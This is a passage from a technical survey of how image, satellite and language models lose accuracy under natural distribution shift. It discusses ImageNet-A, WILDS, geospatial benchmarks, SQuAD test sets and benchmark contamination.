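$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{pm-}k}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\, \min_{x \in F_k(j)} \mathbb{I}[f(x) = y_j].$$

Here $n$ is the number of videos, $F_k(j)$ is the set of accepted frames within $k$ frames of the anchor in video $j$, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a single mistake brings the minimum to 0. The median drop from anchor accuracy to pm-10 accuracy was 16 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10 on YTBB-Robust. Training on video frames raised a ResNet-50's anchor accuracy on ImageNet-Vid-Robust from 67.5% to 80.8%, but the drop to pm-10 accuracy was still 15 points.

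This score is very strict. A network that was right on 99% of frames, with independent errors, would be right on all 20 neighbours only 82% of the time. An earlier study with a looser measure found a loss of about 3%. The drop therefore reflects how often a network's answer changes between neighbouring frames, which matters for a self-driving car. A 16-point drop here is not comparable to a 16-point drop on photographs from a new source.

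### Photographs that one network got wrong

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, wanted photographs that people find easy and networks find hard. They built ImageNet-A in four steps:

1. They downloaded labelled photographs for 200 ImageNet classes from sites including Flickr and iNaturalist, where users post pictures of wildlife.
2. They ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each image. They deleted the image if the networks classified any crop correctly, or if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.
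3. They kept at most 15 images of any one confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx.
4. They picked clear, correctly labelled images by hand.

Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the ResNet-50 filter, 1,452 after the limit on repeated confusions, and 80 in the final test set. The full set has 7,500 images, and the team's graduate students classified about 90% of them correctly.

Ordinary networks score at least 90% on ImageNet photographs of these classes. On ImageNet-A, a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2%. DenseNet-121, a different design that was not used to select the images, also scored about 2%. Hendrycks and colleagues infer that networks share weaknesses, and they give persuasive examples, such as networks associating snow with shovels and feeders with hummingbirds.

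The size of the drop is another matter. The filter removed 89% of the dragonfly photographs, mostly, one would assume, because ResNet-50 could recognise them. Its accuracy on that source was therefore nowhere near 2%. A score on ImageNet-A is, roughly, a conditional probability:

$$\mathrm{acc}_A(f) \approx P(f \text{ is right} \mid \text{ResNet-50 is wrong}).$$

The filtering networks score zero on the filtered images by construction, however easy the original photographs were. Any other network's accuracy depends on how much its mistakes overlap with ResNet-50's. Suppose networks A and B each misclassify 20 of the same 100 images, and 15 of those images are the same for both. A scores 0% and B scores 25% if the test set keeps only the images A got wrong, and the scores swap if it keeps only B's mistakes, even though both networks are 80% accurate on the original 100.

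Taori and colleagues saw the effect of this selection when they plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ImageNet. The curve bends sharply at ResNet-50's accuracy, so they had to fit a separate line on each side. Networks weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance, which is 0.5% with 200 classes, presumably because they fail on most of the images that ResNet-50 gets wrong. Above the bend, each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. The test sets that weren't filtered this way show no such bend. On those, the initial drop is smaller and later networks close the gap slowly.

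The photographs are unlikely to become easier at exactly the accuracy of the network that chose them, so fast progress on ImageNet-A is weak evidence of growing robustness. DeiT-base, a network built on the newer transformer design, reached 28.2% with no training images beyond ImageNet, but some of that gain may come from making different mistakes from ResNet-50. Something similar happened with SWAG, a language test that was also filtered against existing models. The best model scored 59% when the test came out, and two months later a new one scored 86%, matching a human expert.

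### 204 networks, 213 conditions

Any single comparison could be unrepresentative because there are so many test sets and training methods, so Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet networks under 213 test conditions, producing about a billion predictions. They describe 78 of the networks as standard, 86 as having a feature meant to improve robustness, and 30 as trained on far more data than ImageNet. These published counts add up to 194, ten fewer than the total. The robustness features include adversarial training and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images.

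Taori and colleagues' main analysis covers seven natural shifts: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, the anchor frames of each video set, and the change from anchor to worst neighbour in each. Most of the other conditions are synthetic, including adversarial attacks and 38 corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths each. For each shift to a new dataset, their standard test used ImageNet images from the same classes. They then calculated effective robustness, $\rho$, which is a network's accuracy above the trend for standard networks.

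On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and the anchor frames, almost none of the robustness features consistently raised networks above the trend. The main exceptions among accurate networks had trained on more data, but not every network trained on more data rose above the trend. The table gives examples for ImageNetV2.

| Network | Extra training data | ImageNet accuracy | $\rho$ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
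| ResNet-152 | ImageNet's larger version, 11,000 classes | 76.2% | +2.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 1 billion Instagram images | 85.1% | +1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) | 300 million images held by Google | 88.3% | +1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | the same 300 million images | 79.2% | −0.23 |
| BiT-M ResNet-101x3 | ImageNet's larger version, about 21,000 classes | 84.8% | −1.35 |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix augmentation | none | 78.6% | −1.1 |

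The standard networks in the same list range from about −0.9 to +1.0, and two ordinarily trained copies of ResNet-50 are at −0.77 and +0.31, so a single value of +1.1 hardly stands out. The Instagram result is more convincing because four networks trained on those images all come out between +1.3 and +1.6. Even if these gains are real, they are small. NoisyStudent lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, where the trend predicts 8.6.

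The quantity of data can't be the whole explanation, since NoisyStudent and the ResNet-101 in the table used the same 300 million images. NoisyStudent learned by self-training, in which a network trains on labels that another network assigned. Taori and colleagues suggest that the diversity or quality of the labels may matter. They also shrank ImageNet, in one experiment to as little as 1/32 of the images per class and in another to 500, 250 and 125 classes. Accuracy changed but effective robustness didn't. More of the same data therefore doesn't improve effective robustness at that scale, though it might in datasets larger than ImageNet.

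Adversarial training did not help on most of the new datasets, but it did make networks steadier from one video frame to the next. Across all adversarially trained networks, $\rho$ averaged 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. The 4.3 points given earlier are for ResNet-50 variants alone. Adversarial training also lowered overall accuracy. For the ResNet-50 variants, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust. Only NoisyStudent combined high accuracy with a clear gain in steadiness, with a $\rho$ of 2.4 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 7.4 on YTBB-Robust.

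### Why robustness to altered images carried over so weakly

Researchers test networks on altered images partly because they hope that robustness to noise and fog will carry over to images from a new source. To check this, Taori and colleagues correlated the non-standard networks' robustness to altered images with their effective robustness on natural shifts.

| Natural shift | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to adversarial attacks |
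|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, anchor frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |

The figures are low partly because training on an alteration mostly teaches a network to handle that alteration. Taori and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered colour saturation. It lost only 1 point when they changed the saturation of the test images, while an ordinary network lost 12. But on neighbouring video frames it lost 18 points, and the ordinary network lost 19. Networks trained on one corruption often failed even on other corruptions.

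Another reason is that earlier work had overstated the connection. A previous study had found correlations near 0.95 between robustness on video frames and accuracy on images with altered colours, but it had not fully controlled for accuracy on the standard test, which raises both. With that control and cleaner video data, Taori and colleagues found correlations between 0.1 and 0.5.

The kind of change matters too. ObjectNet changes the viewpoint and the room, and pixel noise does not resemble changes like a chair lying on its side in a kitchen. Neighbouring video frames are much closer to adversarial examples, because in both cases the image barely changes and the score depends on the worst version of it. The correlation between resistance to attacks and effective robustness is accordingly high on the video test sets, at 0.84 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.70 on YTBB-Robust.

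Researchers disagreed about renditions. In the ImageNet-R paper, Hendrycks and colleagues present their results as clear evidence against the view, from an early version of Taori and colleagues' study, that such interventions can't help on natural shifts. Hendrycks's team developed DeepAugment, which passes each training image through an image-processing network while randomly disturbing that network's workings. The output has strange textures but still shows a recognisable object. They also used AugMix, which blends several simple random edits of an image. The table below shows their results, converted from error rates to accuracies.

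| Network | Photographs, 200 classes | ImageNet-R | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.1% | 36.1% | 56.0 |
| with pretraining on about 10 times more labelled data | 93.0% | 37.2% | 55.8 |
| with adversarial training | 74.9% | 31.4% | 43.5 |
| with DeepAugment | 92.5% | 42.2% | 50.3 |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0% | 46.8% | 45.2 |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 93.2% | 41.3% | 51.9 |

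Adversarial training gives the smallest gap between accuracy on photographs and on renditions, but also the worst accuracy on renditions, so anyone choosing by the gap alone would pick the wrong network. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix raises accuracy on renditions by 10.7 percentage points and barely lowers it on photographs.

Taori and colleagues then added these networks to their comparison and confirmed the gain, with a $\rho$ of 10.2 points for the ResNet-50 and 11.2 for a larger network. The same networks had no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Hendrycks and colleagues had found a similar limit with Google Street View photographs of shop fronts. When they trained networks on images from North America, error rates roughly doubled on images from France, whichever augmentation they used.

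The two sets of results are compatible. Augmentation that scrambles texture helps when the shift changes texture, but does little when the shift changes building architecture or viewpoint. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that no method they tested helped consistently. Their counterexample rules out the claim that training on altered images never helps with real ones, but it doesn't justify using a corruption benchmark in place of data from a new source.

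Networks trained on more data had the largest effective robustness on ImageNet-R, up to 29.1 points. Several of them were trained on the billion Instagram images and may already have seen renditions, since people post drawings and toys on Instagram. Taori and colleagues asked the researchers behind the Instagram dataset how many renditions it contained, but had no figure when they published.

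## Drops in hospitals, wildlife cameras, satellite images and other field data

The test sets described so far mostly show everyday objects. WILDS, a benchmark Koh and colleagues released in 2020, collects practical tasks from medicine, ecology and other fields, such as finding tumours, counting wheat heads and mapping poverty. Ordinary networks scored lower under shift on all ten of its datasets. However, the team had picked datasets on which scores fall, and the size of each loss depends heavily on what the score under shift is compared with.

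### Separating a shift from a harder test

Koh and colleagues chose the datasets with specialists from each field. Each dataset had to show a large drop, and its split into training and test data had to resemble a real use. The training data also had to come from several sources, so that a network could in principle learn what stays the same across them.

As the wheat example showed earlier, a gap can also arise because the new data are harder for any network. Write $A(P \to Q)$ for the score of a network trained on source $P$ and tested on source $Q$. The ordinary gap then splits into two parts:

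$$A(P \to P) - A(P \to Q) = \underbrace{[A(P \to P) - A(Q \to Q)]}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} + \underbrace{[A(Q \to Q) - A(P \to Q)]}_{\text{lost generalization}}$$

The last bracket is the loss caused by training on data from a source other than $Q$. None of the ten datasets has enough data from $Q$ to measure this loss directly. Where they can, Koh and colleagues instead use the mixed training described earlier, keeping the amount of training data about the same. They report both this comparison and the ordinary one for five tasks.

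| Task | Ordinary gap | Gap to a network with mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat heads in field photographs | 77.1 − 51.2 = 25.9 | 63.3 − 49.6 = 13.7 |
| Land use in satellite images, worst region | 58.3 − 32.3 = 26.0 | 48.6 − 32.3 = 16.3 |
| Tumours in tissue slides | 93.2 − 70.3 = 22.9 | 82.9 − 71.0 = 11.9 |
| Genetic treatments in cell images | 35.9 − 29.9 = 6.0 | 39.8 − 29.9 = 9.9 |
| Village wealth, correlation | 0.57 − 0.45 = 0.12 | 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15 |

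On wheat, mixed training closes about half of the ordinary gap, which is the part due to lost generalization. The remaining half suggests that the test fields are harder. On cell images, the ordinary comparison understates the effect of the shift because the new data contain slightly more of a cell type on which networks are more accurate.

With mixed training, the network has to fit both sources at once, so it may do worse on the new one than a network trained only on that source. The figure for tumour slides is especially likely to be too low, because the team moved only one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set.

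The other five tasks needed different comparisons. The wildlife photographs come from 323 cameras and the computer code from 8,421 repositories. The team assigned cameras and repositories at random to training or test, so neither set should be much harder than the other, and the ordinary gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores is a reasonable measure. In the molecule dataset, each test molecule has a structural core that no other molecule shares, so there were no close relatives to add to the training set. The team instead reshuffled all the molecules and split them at random. For online comments and product reviews, the "in-distribution" figure is the average score over the whole test set, and the "out-of-distribution" figure is the score on a part of it where the model does poorly.

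The choice of data used to tune a network can also change the gap. Koh and colleagues tuned their networks on data from sources that were in neither the training nor the test data, and expected this to lower the ID scores slightly. The effect was large on tumour slides, where tuning on data from the training hospitals would have given 98.7% ID and 65.8% OOD accuracy, a gap of 33 points instead of the benchmark's 23.

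### The drops on all ten tasks

The wildlife photograph task uses macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each species, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one. A species' F1 score combines precision (the share of the network's "ocelot" labels that are right) with recall (the share of ocelots it finds). The molecule task uses average precision, which measures how well a network ranks the few active molecules above the many inactive ones.

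| Task | What is new or different in the OOD test | Score | ID | OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| Animal species in wildlife photographs | Camera | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Land use in satellite images | Later years, worst region | Accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| Village wealth from satellite images | Country | Correlation, lower of urban and rural | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
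| Toxic online comments | Worst group | Accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| Star ratings of product reviews | Reviewer at the 10th percentile | Accuracy | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |
| Code completion | Code repository | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |
| Wheat heads in field photographs | Continent | Accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| Genetic treatments in cell images | Laboratory batch | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
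| Biological activity of molecules | Molecular structure | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 |

A 16-point fall in macro F1 isn't equivalent to a 16-point fall in accuracy, so the gaps can't sensibly be ranked or averaged. The networks were also modest for their time, such as ResNet-50 for images and DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, for text. Entrants in an earlier public competition reached nearly perfect accuracy on the cell images that WILDS uses for testing, far above the 29.9% in the table. They had fuller images and larger networks, and they also exploited the regular layout of the experiments, which Koh and colleagues don't regard as a real improvement in generalization.

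### One outside hospital is a small sample

The tumour task uses about 450,000 small patches cut from 50 slides of lymph node tissue, ten from each of five hospitals in the Netherlands. Half of the patches contain tumour, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Three hospitals supplied the training data, a fourth supplied the tuning data, and the fifth supplied the final test data.

The network's accuracy was 93.2% on new patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. The drop is probably due to the dyes that laboratories use to stain tissue, because the resulting colours differ between laboratories. Adding a single slide from the fifth hospital to the training set raised accuracy on that hospital's other nine slides from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the tissue itself was not too hard to classify.

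In medicine, the accepted check on a network is external validation, a test on patients from a hospital that supplied no training data. Developers often skip it because such data are hard to get. The WILDS results suggest that one outside hospital is too few, since the measured loss would have been 8 points using only the fourth hospital and 23 using only the fifth. Neither figure represents a typical hospital. Koh and colleagues picked the fifth because its patches looked the most unusual, and they stopped training when accuracy at the fourth was highest, which makes the loss there look smaller. With ten slides per hospital, differences between individual patients may also affect the results. Results at the fifth hospital also varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

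A network can lose accuracy even within the hospital where it was trained. Koh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a change of electronic record system lowered performance and the choice of scanner or technician affected a network's predictions. But they warn against blaming every disparity in medicine on distribution shift. Patients may fare worse because they have less access to care, or because developers trained the network to predict the wrong outcome.

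### Where the losses fall in the field

Ecologists use camera traps, which take a photograph when something warm moves past. WILDS trained networks on photographs from 243 of these cameras to recognize 182 classes, including "no animal", and tested them on 48 other cameras. Macro F1 fell from 47.0 to 31.0, while accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. About a third of the photographs are empty and a few common species dominate the rest, so a network can keep most of its accuracy while getting much worse at recognizing rare animals, which are often the ones ecologists most need to count.

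The likely reason is that each camera always records the same background and the same local animals. A network can learn to associate a particular clearing with agoutis, which doesn't help it classify photographs from a camera elsewhere. Some labels are also wrong, because some ecologists assign the same animal to every photograph in a burst, even those taken after it has left, but these errors affect old and new cameras alike.

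Average scores can also hide large differences between places. The wheat networks were trained on European fields and tested on 21 sets of photographs from North America and Australia. They scored 1.2 points lower than networks with mixed training on a field in Saskatoon, Canada, and 31.0 points lower on one in Maricopa in the United States. Even the networks with mixed training reached only 48.9% on the Maricopa photographs, partly because leaves hid some of the wheat. Four sets from Kansas are better evidence of lost generalization, because networks with mixed training scored 68% to 74% on them and networks trained only on European fields scored about 20 to 24 points lower.

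In the satellite task, a network classifies images by land or building use, with 62 categories. The network was trained on images taken before 2013, and the final test used images from 2016 onwards. Between the two periods, average accuracy fell from 59.7% to 53.0%, but in Africa, which had been among the network's best regions, it fell from 69.1% to 32.3%.

Africa has few training images, but so does Oceania, where accuracy was still highest at 59.1%. The mix of categories differs between Africa and elsewhere, with more single homes and fewer recreational facilities. This difference alone doesn't explain the fall, because it would also have lowered accuracy on the earlier images. Koh and colleagues suggest that Africa may have changed more over those years and may look less like the regions with plenty of data. They also checked for an effect from a new satellite sensor introduced in 2014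 and found a gradual decline, with no sharp break. Testing for changes over time or between regions alone would have missed most of the accuracy loss.

The poverty-mapping test measures how well a network's estimates of household wealth in villages across 23 African countries correlate with survey results. In countries absent from the training data, the overall correlation fell only from 0.82 to 0.78, but much of that correlation comes from distinguishing towns from countryside. Among rural villages, it fell from 0.57 to 0.46, and mixed training raised it to 0.60. Signs of wealth may vary by country. In Kenya and Uganda, for example, metal roofs tend to mark richer households and thatched roofs poorer ones, but this may not hold elsewhere.

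The drop also depends on how much the areas shown in the ID test images overlap with those in the training images. The researchers who assembled the poverty data allowed no overlap and found a much smaller loss in new countries. WILDS allows overlap, so its networks can partly memorize a neighbourhood, which raises the ID score. Koh and colleagues defend this by arguing that memorizing places becomes a workable strategy as surveys cover more of a country.

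### Comments and reviews

The largest gap in WILDS is 36.2 points, between a network's accuracy on all online comments in the test set (92.2%) and its accuracy on the worst of 16 overlapping groups of those comments (56.0%). Each group contains comments that mention one of eight identities (such as Muslim, female or Black) and that people had judged either toxic or non-toxic. Training and test comments come from the same platform, so this gap doesn't come from a change of source in the sense used elsewhere here.

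Toxic comments are a minority, so a network that usually predicts "not toxic" has high average accuracy. Giving toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight in training raised accuracy in the worst group to 69.2% and lowered the average to 89.8%. More than a third of the gap therefore came from an imbalance that simple reweighting corrects. The groups are too small to train a separate network on each, so nobody knows how much of the rest is due to comments that are harder to judge.

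Chance accounts for part of the gap on product reviews. The network predicts star ratings from the text, and the OOD figure is its accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, so it does better for about nine reviewers in ten. Each reviewer has only 75 test reviews. If the network's true accuracy were 71.9% for every reviewer, chance would still put the 10th percentile at 65.4%, which explains 6.5 of the 18.1 points. The remaining 11.6 reflect real differences between reviewers, some of whom may write reviews that are a poor guide to their star ratings.

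Most of those differences also exist among reviewers whose other reviews were in the training data. For them, average accuracy was 74.7% and 10th-percentile accuracy was 57.3%. For new reviewers, the average was 2.8 points lower and the 10th percentile 3.5 points lower. The 7.5-point loss on code completion is more clearly due to new sources, because it is the difference in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar repositories.

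### Real shifts that cost little

WILDS left out datasets whose scores hardly fell under distribution shift, so its ten performance gaps cannot be used to estimate how often a new data source causes a large loss. Koh and colleagues also published several of the shifts they had rejected.

| Shift | Loss in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Driving photographs, from New York to California | 1.0 point |
| Driving photographs, from mixed times of day to dusk and night | none (gain of 2.6) |
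| Amazon reviews, from 2000–2013 to 2014–2018 | at most 1.1 points |
| Yelp reviews, from 2006–2013 to 2014–2019 | about 3 points at most |
| Yelp reviews, from familiar to new reviewers | none (gain of 0.6) |

(The two rows on changes over time compare the network with one trained on the later reviews.)

The driving task only required networks to detect which of nine kinds of object, such as buses or traffic lights, appeared in each picture. Using the same photographs, other researchers had found that networks scored lower at night when they had to draw a box around each object or trace its outline. A car's tail lights may be enough to show that a car is there, but they don't show where it ends. The same change of data can therefore lower accuracy on one task but not on another.

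A network trained on Amazon reviews of books, films, electronics and household goods scored 75.2% on clothing reviews, compared with 83.0% for a network trained on clothing reviews. The difference was two points on pet supplies and small or absent on most other categories. Some of the comparison networks were trained on fewer reviews, so this test may miss some losses.

In two other rejected datasets, scores differed greatly between groups, but failure to generalize explained little or only part of the difference. One dataset recorded police stops in New York, and the task was to predict which people stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. When the model's threshold was set to catch 60% of the weapons across the city, 22.4% of the people flagged in Manhattan had a weapon, against 7.5% in the Bronx. Training on the same amount of data from the Bronx alone left the Bronx figure at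 7.4%, so a lack of Bronx training data doesn't explain the low figure. Koh and colleagues, who oppose the policy behind these stops, suspect that biased policing made the data noisier for some groups.

The other dataset concerned MAX, a protein that attaches to DNA at different places in different cell types. Networks trained on other cell types had an average precision of 68.3 on those types and 45.0 on liver cells. A network trained on liver cells reached only 57.6 on them, so 10.7 points of the 23.3-point gap reflect a harder test and the other 12.6 reflect lost generalization. The team left this dataset out because results varied so much between cell types. For a second protein, a single network couldn't fit all the cell types at once, so a better method for handling shift would probably not have helped.

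### Training methods designed for shift

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all training examples, whatever their source. WILDS compared it with three methods that use information about the source. CORAL adds a penalty if the network's internal features have different means and covariances in different sources. IRM adds a penalty if the best way to turn those features into an answer differs between sources. Group DRO concentrates on whichever source or group $d$ currently has the highest expected loss $\ell$:

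$$\min_f \; \max_d \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_d}\,[\ell(f(x), y)].$$

The only clear improvement was on online comments, where Group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%, though simply reweighting toxic comments had already reached 69.2%. On wildlife photographs, CORAL scored 32.8 and ordinary training 31.0, a difference not much larger than the usual variation between runs. Elsewhere, ordinary training did as well or better, sometimes by a wide margin. It got 70.3% on tumour slides, where CORAL got 59.5%, and 29.9% on cell images, where IRM got 8.2%.

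On molecules, the penalties kept the networks from learning even the training data. CORAL's average precision on that data was 20.0, against 36.1 for ordinary training. On several datasets, the best penalty strength found was the weakest one tried. The methods were mostly invented for other problems, and some need more examples per source than these datasets provide.

*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) found that training on unlabelled data from the new source also had limited success. Such data can be available early, since a hospital can share slides long before anyone has marked the tumours. The paper added unlabelled data to eight of the ten WILDS datasets and tested methods that make features look alike across sources, methods that train on the network's own predictions, and methods that first learn from images or text without labels.

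Methods designed for one field have done better. According to Koh and colleagues, other researchers closed the gap on a variant of the tumour data by varying the stain colours in the training slides. For wildlife photographs, it usually helps to find the animal with a separate detector and classify only that part of the image. Both methods rely on knowing what changes between sources, and the detector also relies on a large extra collection of photographs. WILDS left them out of its main comparison because that comparison was meant to test general methods.

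### Satellite models pretrained on unlabelled images

Satellites produce far more images than anyone can label, so researchers have pretrained networks on large unlabelled collections. They hope these "geospatial foundation models" will adapt to many tasks and places with few labels. In *EarthShift*, Doerksen and Kerner (2026) tested eight of these models on 11 tasks. They paired familiar data with data that differed in one of five broad ways, including time, location, scale and sensor.

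The models did around 20% worse on the shifted data, whatever their size, design, pretraining or method of fine-tuning. They were about as robust as general vision models and even networks trained only on the labelled task data. No model was best on every type of shift. With full fine-tuning, the top three each came first on one or two types.

The 20% figure compares scores on two datasets, so it may partly reflect a difference in difficulty. The pretraining finding, that geospatial models showed no general advantage, is less affected because a harder second dataset would be harder for every model.

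Gordon, Belongie and colleagues (2026), in *MMEarth-Bench*, found a similar weakness with a stricter geographical split. Their five tasks are to estimate plant biomass and three soil properties, and to predict which of 100 mammal species occur in an area. They held out all of Africa as the shifted test set because field measurements there are often scarce and people may well use models trained on other regions. They included only mammal species whose historic range covers at least 6,000 square kilometres both inside and outside Africa, so that the network had a chance to learn every species in the test.

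All seven pretrained models tested had trouble with data from Africa. Pretraining tended to help when labels were scarce, but it didn't make the models generalize well to a new continent. Each location in the dataset comes with 12 kinds of data, such as radar, elevation and temperature, and giving a model more of them sometimes widened the gap. This may be because a network learns relationships, such as those between climate and soil, that hold in one part of the world but not in another.

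Gordon and colleagues also offer a partial remedy. Before the network makes a prediction, they train it to reconstruct all 12 kinds of data for the new locations, which requires no labels there. This improved results for every model and task, in Africa and elsewhere. Because it also helps in familiar regions, better results in Africa don't by themselves mean a smaller gap.

Extra input can reduce a model's performance even when the location stays the same. GeoCrossBench, a benchmark for moving models between satellite sensors, reports drops of 5 to 25% when models receive additional spectral bands at test time. A spectral band is the part of an image recorded at one range of wavelengths, such as red or near-infrared light. The added bands contain more information about the ground, but the models had not learned to use them for the task.

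According to *RSPDBench* (2026), tests such as EarthShift and GeoCrossBench usually change several things at once, which makes it hard to trace a failure to one cause. *RSPDBench* instead applies controlled defects to satellite images, one of the synthetic shifts discussed earlier. This makes the cause clear, but the results may not carry over to a real change of region or sensor.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Corley (2026) retested geospatial models under simulated changes in satellite images and with different amounts of training data. The models' ranking changed substantially under most conditions, whereas the ranking of networks on ImageNetV2 had barely changed. Someone who chooses a satellite model by its score on clean images may pick one that does worse than its rivals in use.

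## Drops in language tasks

Researchers have measured natural shift in text much as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet, by applying a dataset's original collection procedure to new material. This gave unusually clean results for question-answering systems up to 2020. It works less well for today's large language models, because outsiders rarely know what text the models were trained on, and some models were trained on the test questions.

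### Questions about news, Reddit posts and product reviews

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) pairs paragraphs from Wikipedia with questions about them, and a system answers by selecting a run of words from the paragraph. Miller, Krauth and colleagues built four new test sets for SQuAD in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020). One used other Wikipedia articles from the original list, as they stood in mid-2016. The other three used New York Times articles, Reddit posts, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen goods. Crowd workers wrote the questions and answers with the original interface, instructions and pay, and the team matched the passages to SQuAD's in length, so the source of the text was almost the only thing that changed.

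The usual score is F1, as for the wildlife photographs, but here it compares words, so an answer that overlaps with the recorded one gets partial credit. Precision $P$ is the share of the system's words that appear in the recorded answer, and recall $R$ is the share of the recorded answer's words that the system gave:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

One question about a New York Times passage asks in which sport the author's family could field a team, and the recorded answer is "baseball". The answer "full baseball team" would have a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of 0.5. Its exact-match score would be 0. Each question has several recorded answers, and the system's answer is scored against the closest one. The final score is the average over all questions, multiplied by 100.

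Miller and colleagues ran more than 100 unmodified systems from SQuAD's public leaderboard on the new questions. As a control, some of the researchers practised on 500 training questions and then answered about 1,000 from each test set.

| Source of the new passages | Average drop in F1, systems | Drop in F1, people |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
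| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The people lost almost as much on new Wikipedia passages as on Amazon reviews, so hardly any of their loss on the reviews comes from the type of text. Subtracting the Wikipedia drop from the Amazon drop leaves 0.3 points for the people and about 16 points for the systems.

The systems' scores drop more on text that is less like Wikipedia, though this likeness is only an informal judgment. News articles are edited prose, as Wikipedia entries are, while Amazon reviews usually aren't. To explain the drop, Miller and colleagues sorted the questions by type of answer, sentence structure and the reasoning required, then calculated how far the scores should fall if only the mix of questions had changed. None of these factors explained much. In a hand-labelled sample, Reddit and Amazon questions needed outside knowledge to match their wording to the passage about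 twice as often as SQuAD questions, but even this difference accounted for almost none of the drop.

Better systems generally lost less. On Amazon reviews, XLNet-123, one of the top systems, fell by 9.2 points, while AllenNLP BiDAF, a much weaker one, fell by 21.0. One exception was the plain XLNet, which ranked first on SQuAD but lost nearly 10 points on New York Times articles, where BERT, another leading system, lost 2.1. Miller and colleagues found no evidence of overfitting to the old test. The best systems did lose slightly more than the weak ones on new Wikipedia passages, which could be a sign of mild overfitting, but they lost no more than people did.

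Training on more varied data helped some systems. Delphi, which was trained on six question-answering datasets including SQuAD, beat every SQuAD-only system on the Reddit and Amazon test sets. Many others trained on the same six datasets gained little or nothing, and all stayed well below the human scores.

### When nobody knows what is in-distribution

Wikipedia counts as in-distribution for a SQuAD system because the system's training questions are based on Wikipedia articles. For large language models, as for CLIP, the term "in-distribution" is partly a convention. The web pages they learn from may include news, forum posts and reviews, and developers seldom list those pages, so no ordinary source of text is clearly out-of-distribution.

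A model's training cutoff, the date its training data end, can be uncertain. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, found stated cutoffs ranging from June 2024 to June 2026, but none from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot.

The other difficulty is contamination, which means that test questions and their answers have ended up in the training data. A lower score on new questions can then have three causes, which add up to the measured drop:

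$$\text{old score} - \text{new score} = \text{gain from memorised items} + \text{difference in difficulty} + \text{loss from shift}.$$

The training data of some language models included the test answers. This makes the first term a more serious problem than it was for Recht and colleagues, who tested networks that designers had only tuned to score well on the old images.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives direct evidence of leakage from four public base models, which have only been pretrained. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, answered it, and then kept writing. Another item from the same test counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any options and the recorded answer, none of which had been in its input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school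 arithmetic problems. It also copied a typing error. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* then recomputes each model's scores with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 tests falls from 85.2 to 68.6, which moves it from first place among the four models to last. DeepSeek's average falls by only 1.5 points.

The adjustment is harsh because it assumes that a model would have failed every item it can recite. It lowers ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91.2% to 17.2%, yet ERNIE correctly answered about 86% of the items it didn't recite, which make up 19.9% of the test, and 92% of those it did. This six-point gap may understate the effect of memorisation. A model that can recite four-fifths of a test has probably seen the rest, so this test can't measure ERNIE's real ability at school arithmetic.

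Familiarity with a test's material can also raise a model's score when the model isn't reciting a memorized answer. In SWE-bench Verified, models have to fix real bugs in open-source projects. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites a study in which models that saw only the bug report identified the faulty file with up to 76% accuracy on this test and up to 53% on other projects. Some of that difference may come from general knowledge of popular projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) nevertheless calls the test "increasingly contaminated" and recommends a different one.

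### Freshly written arithmetic

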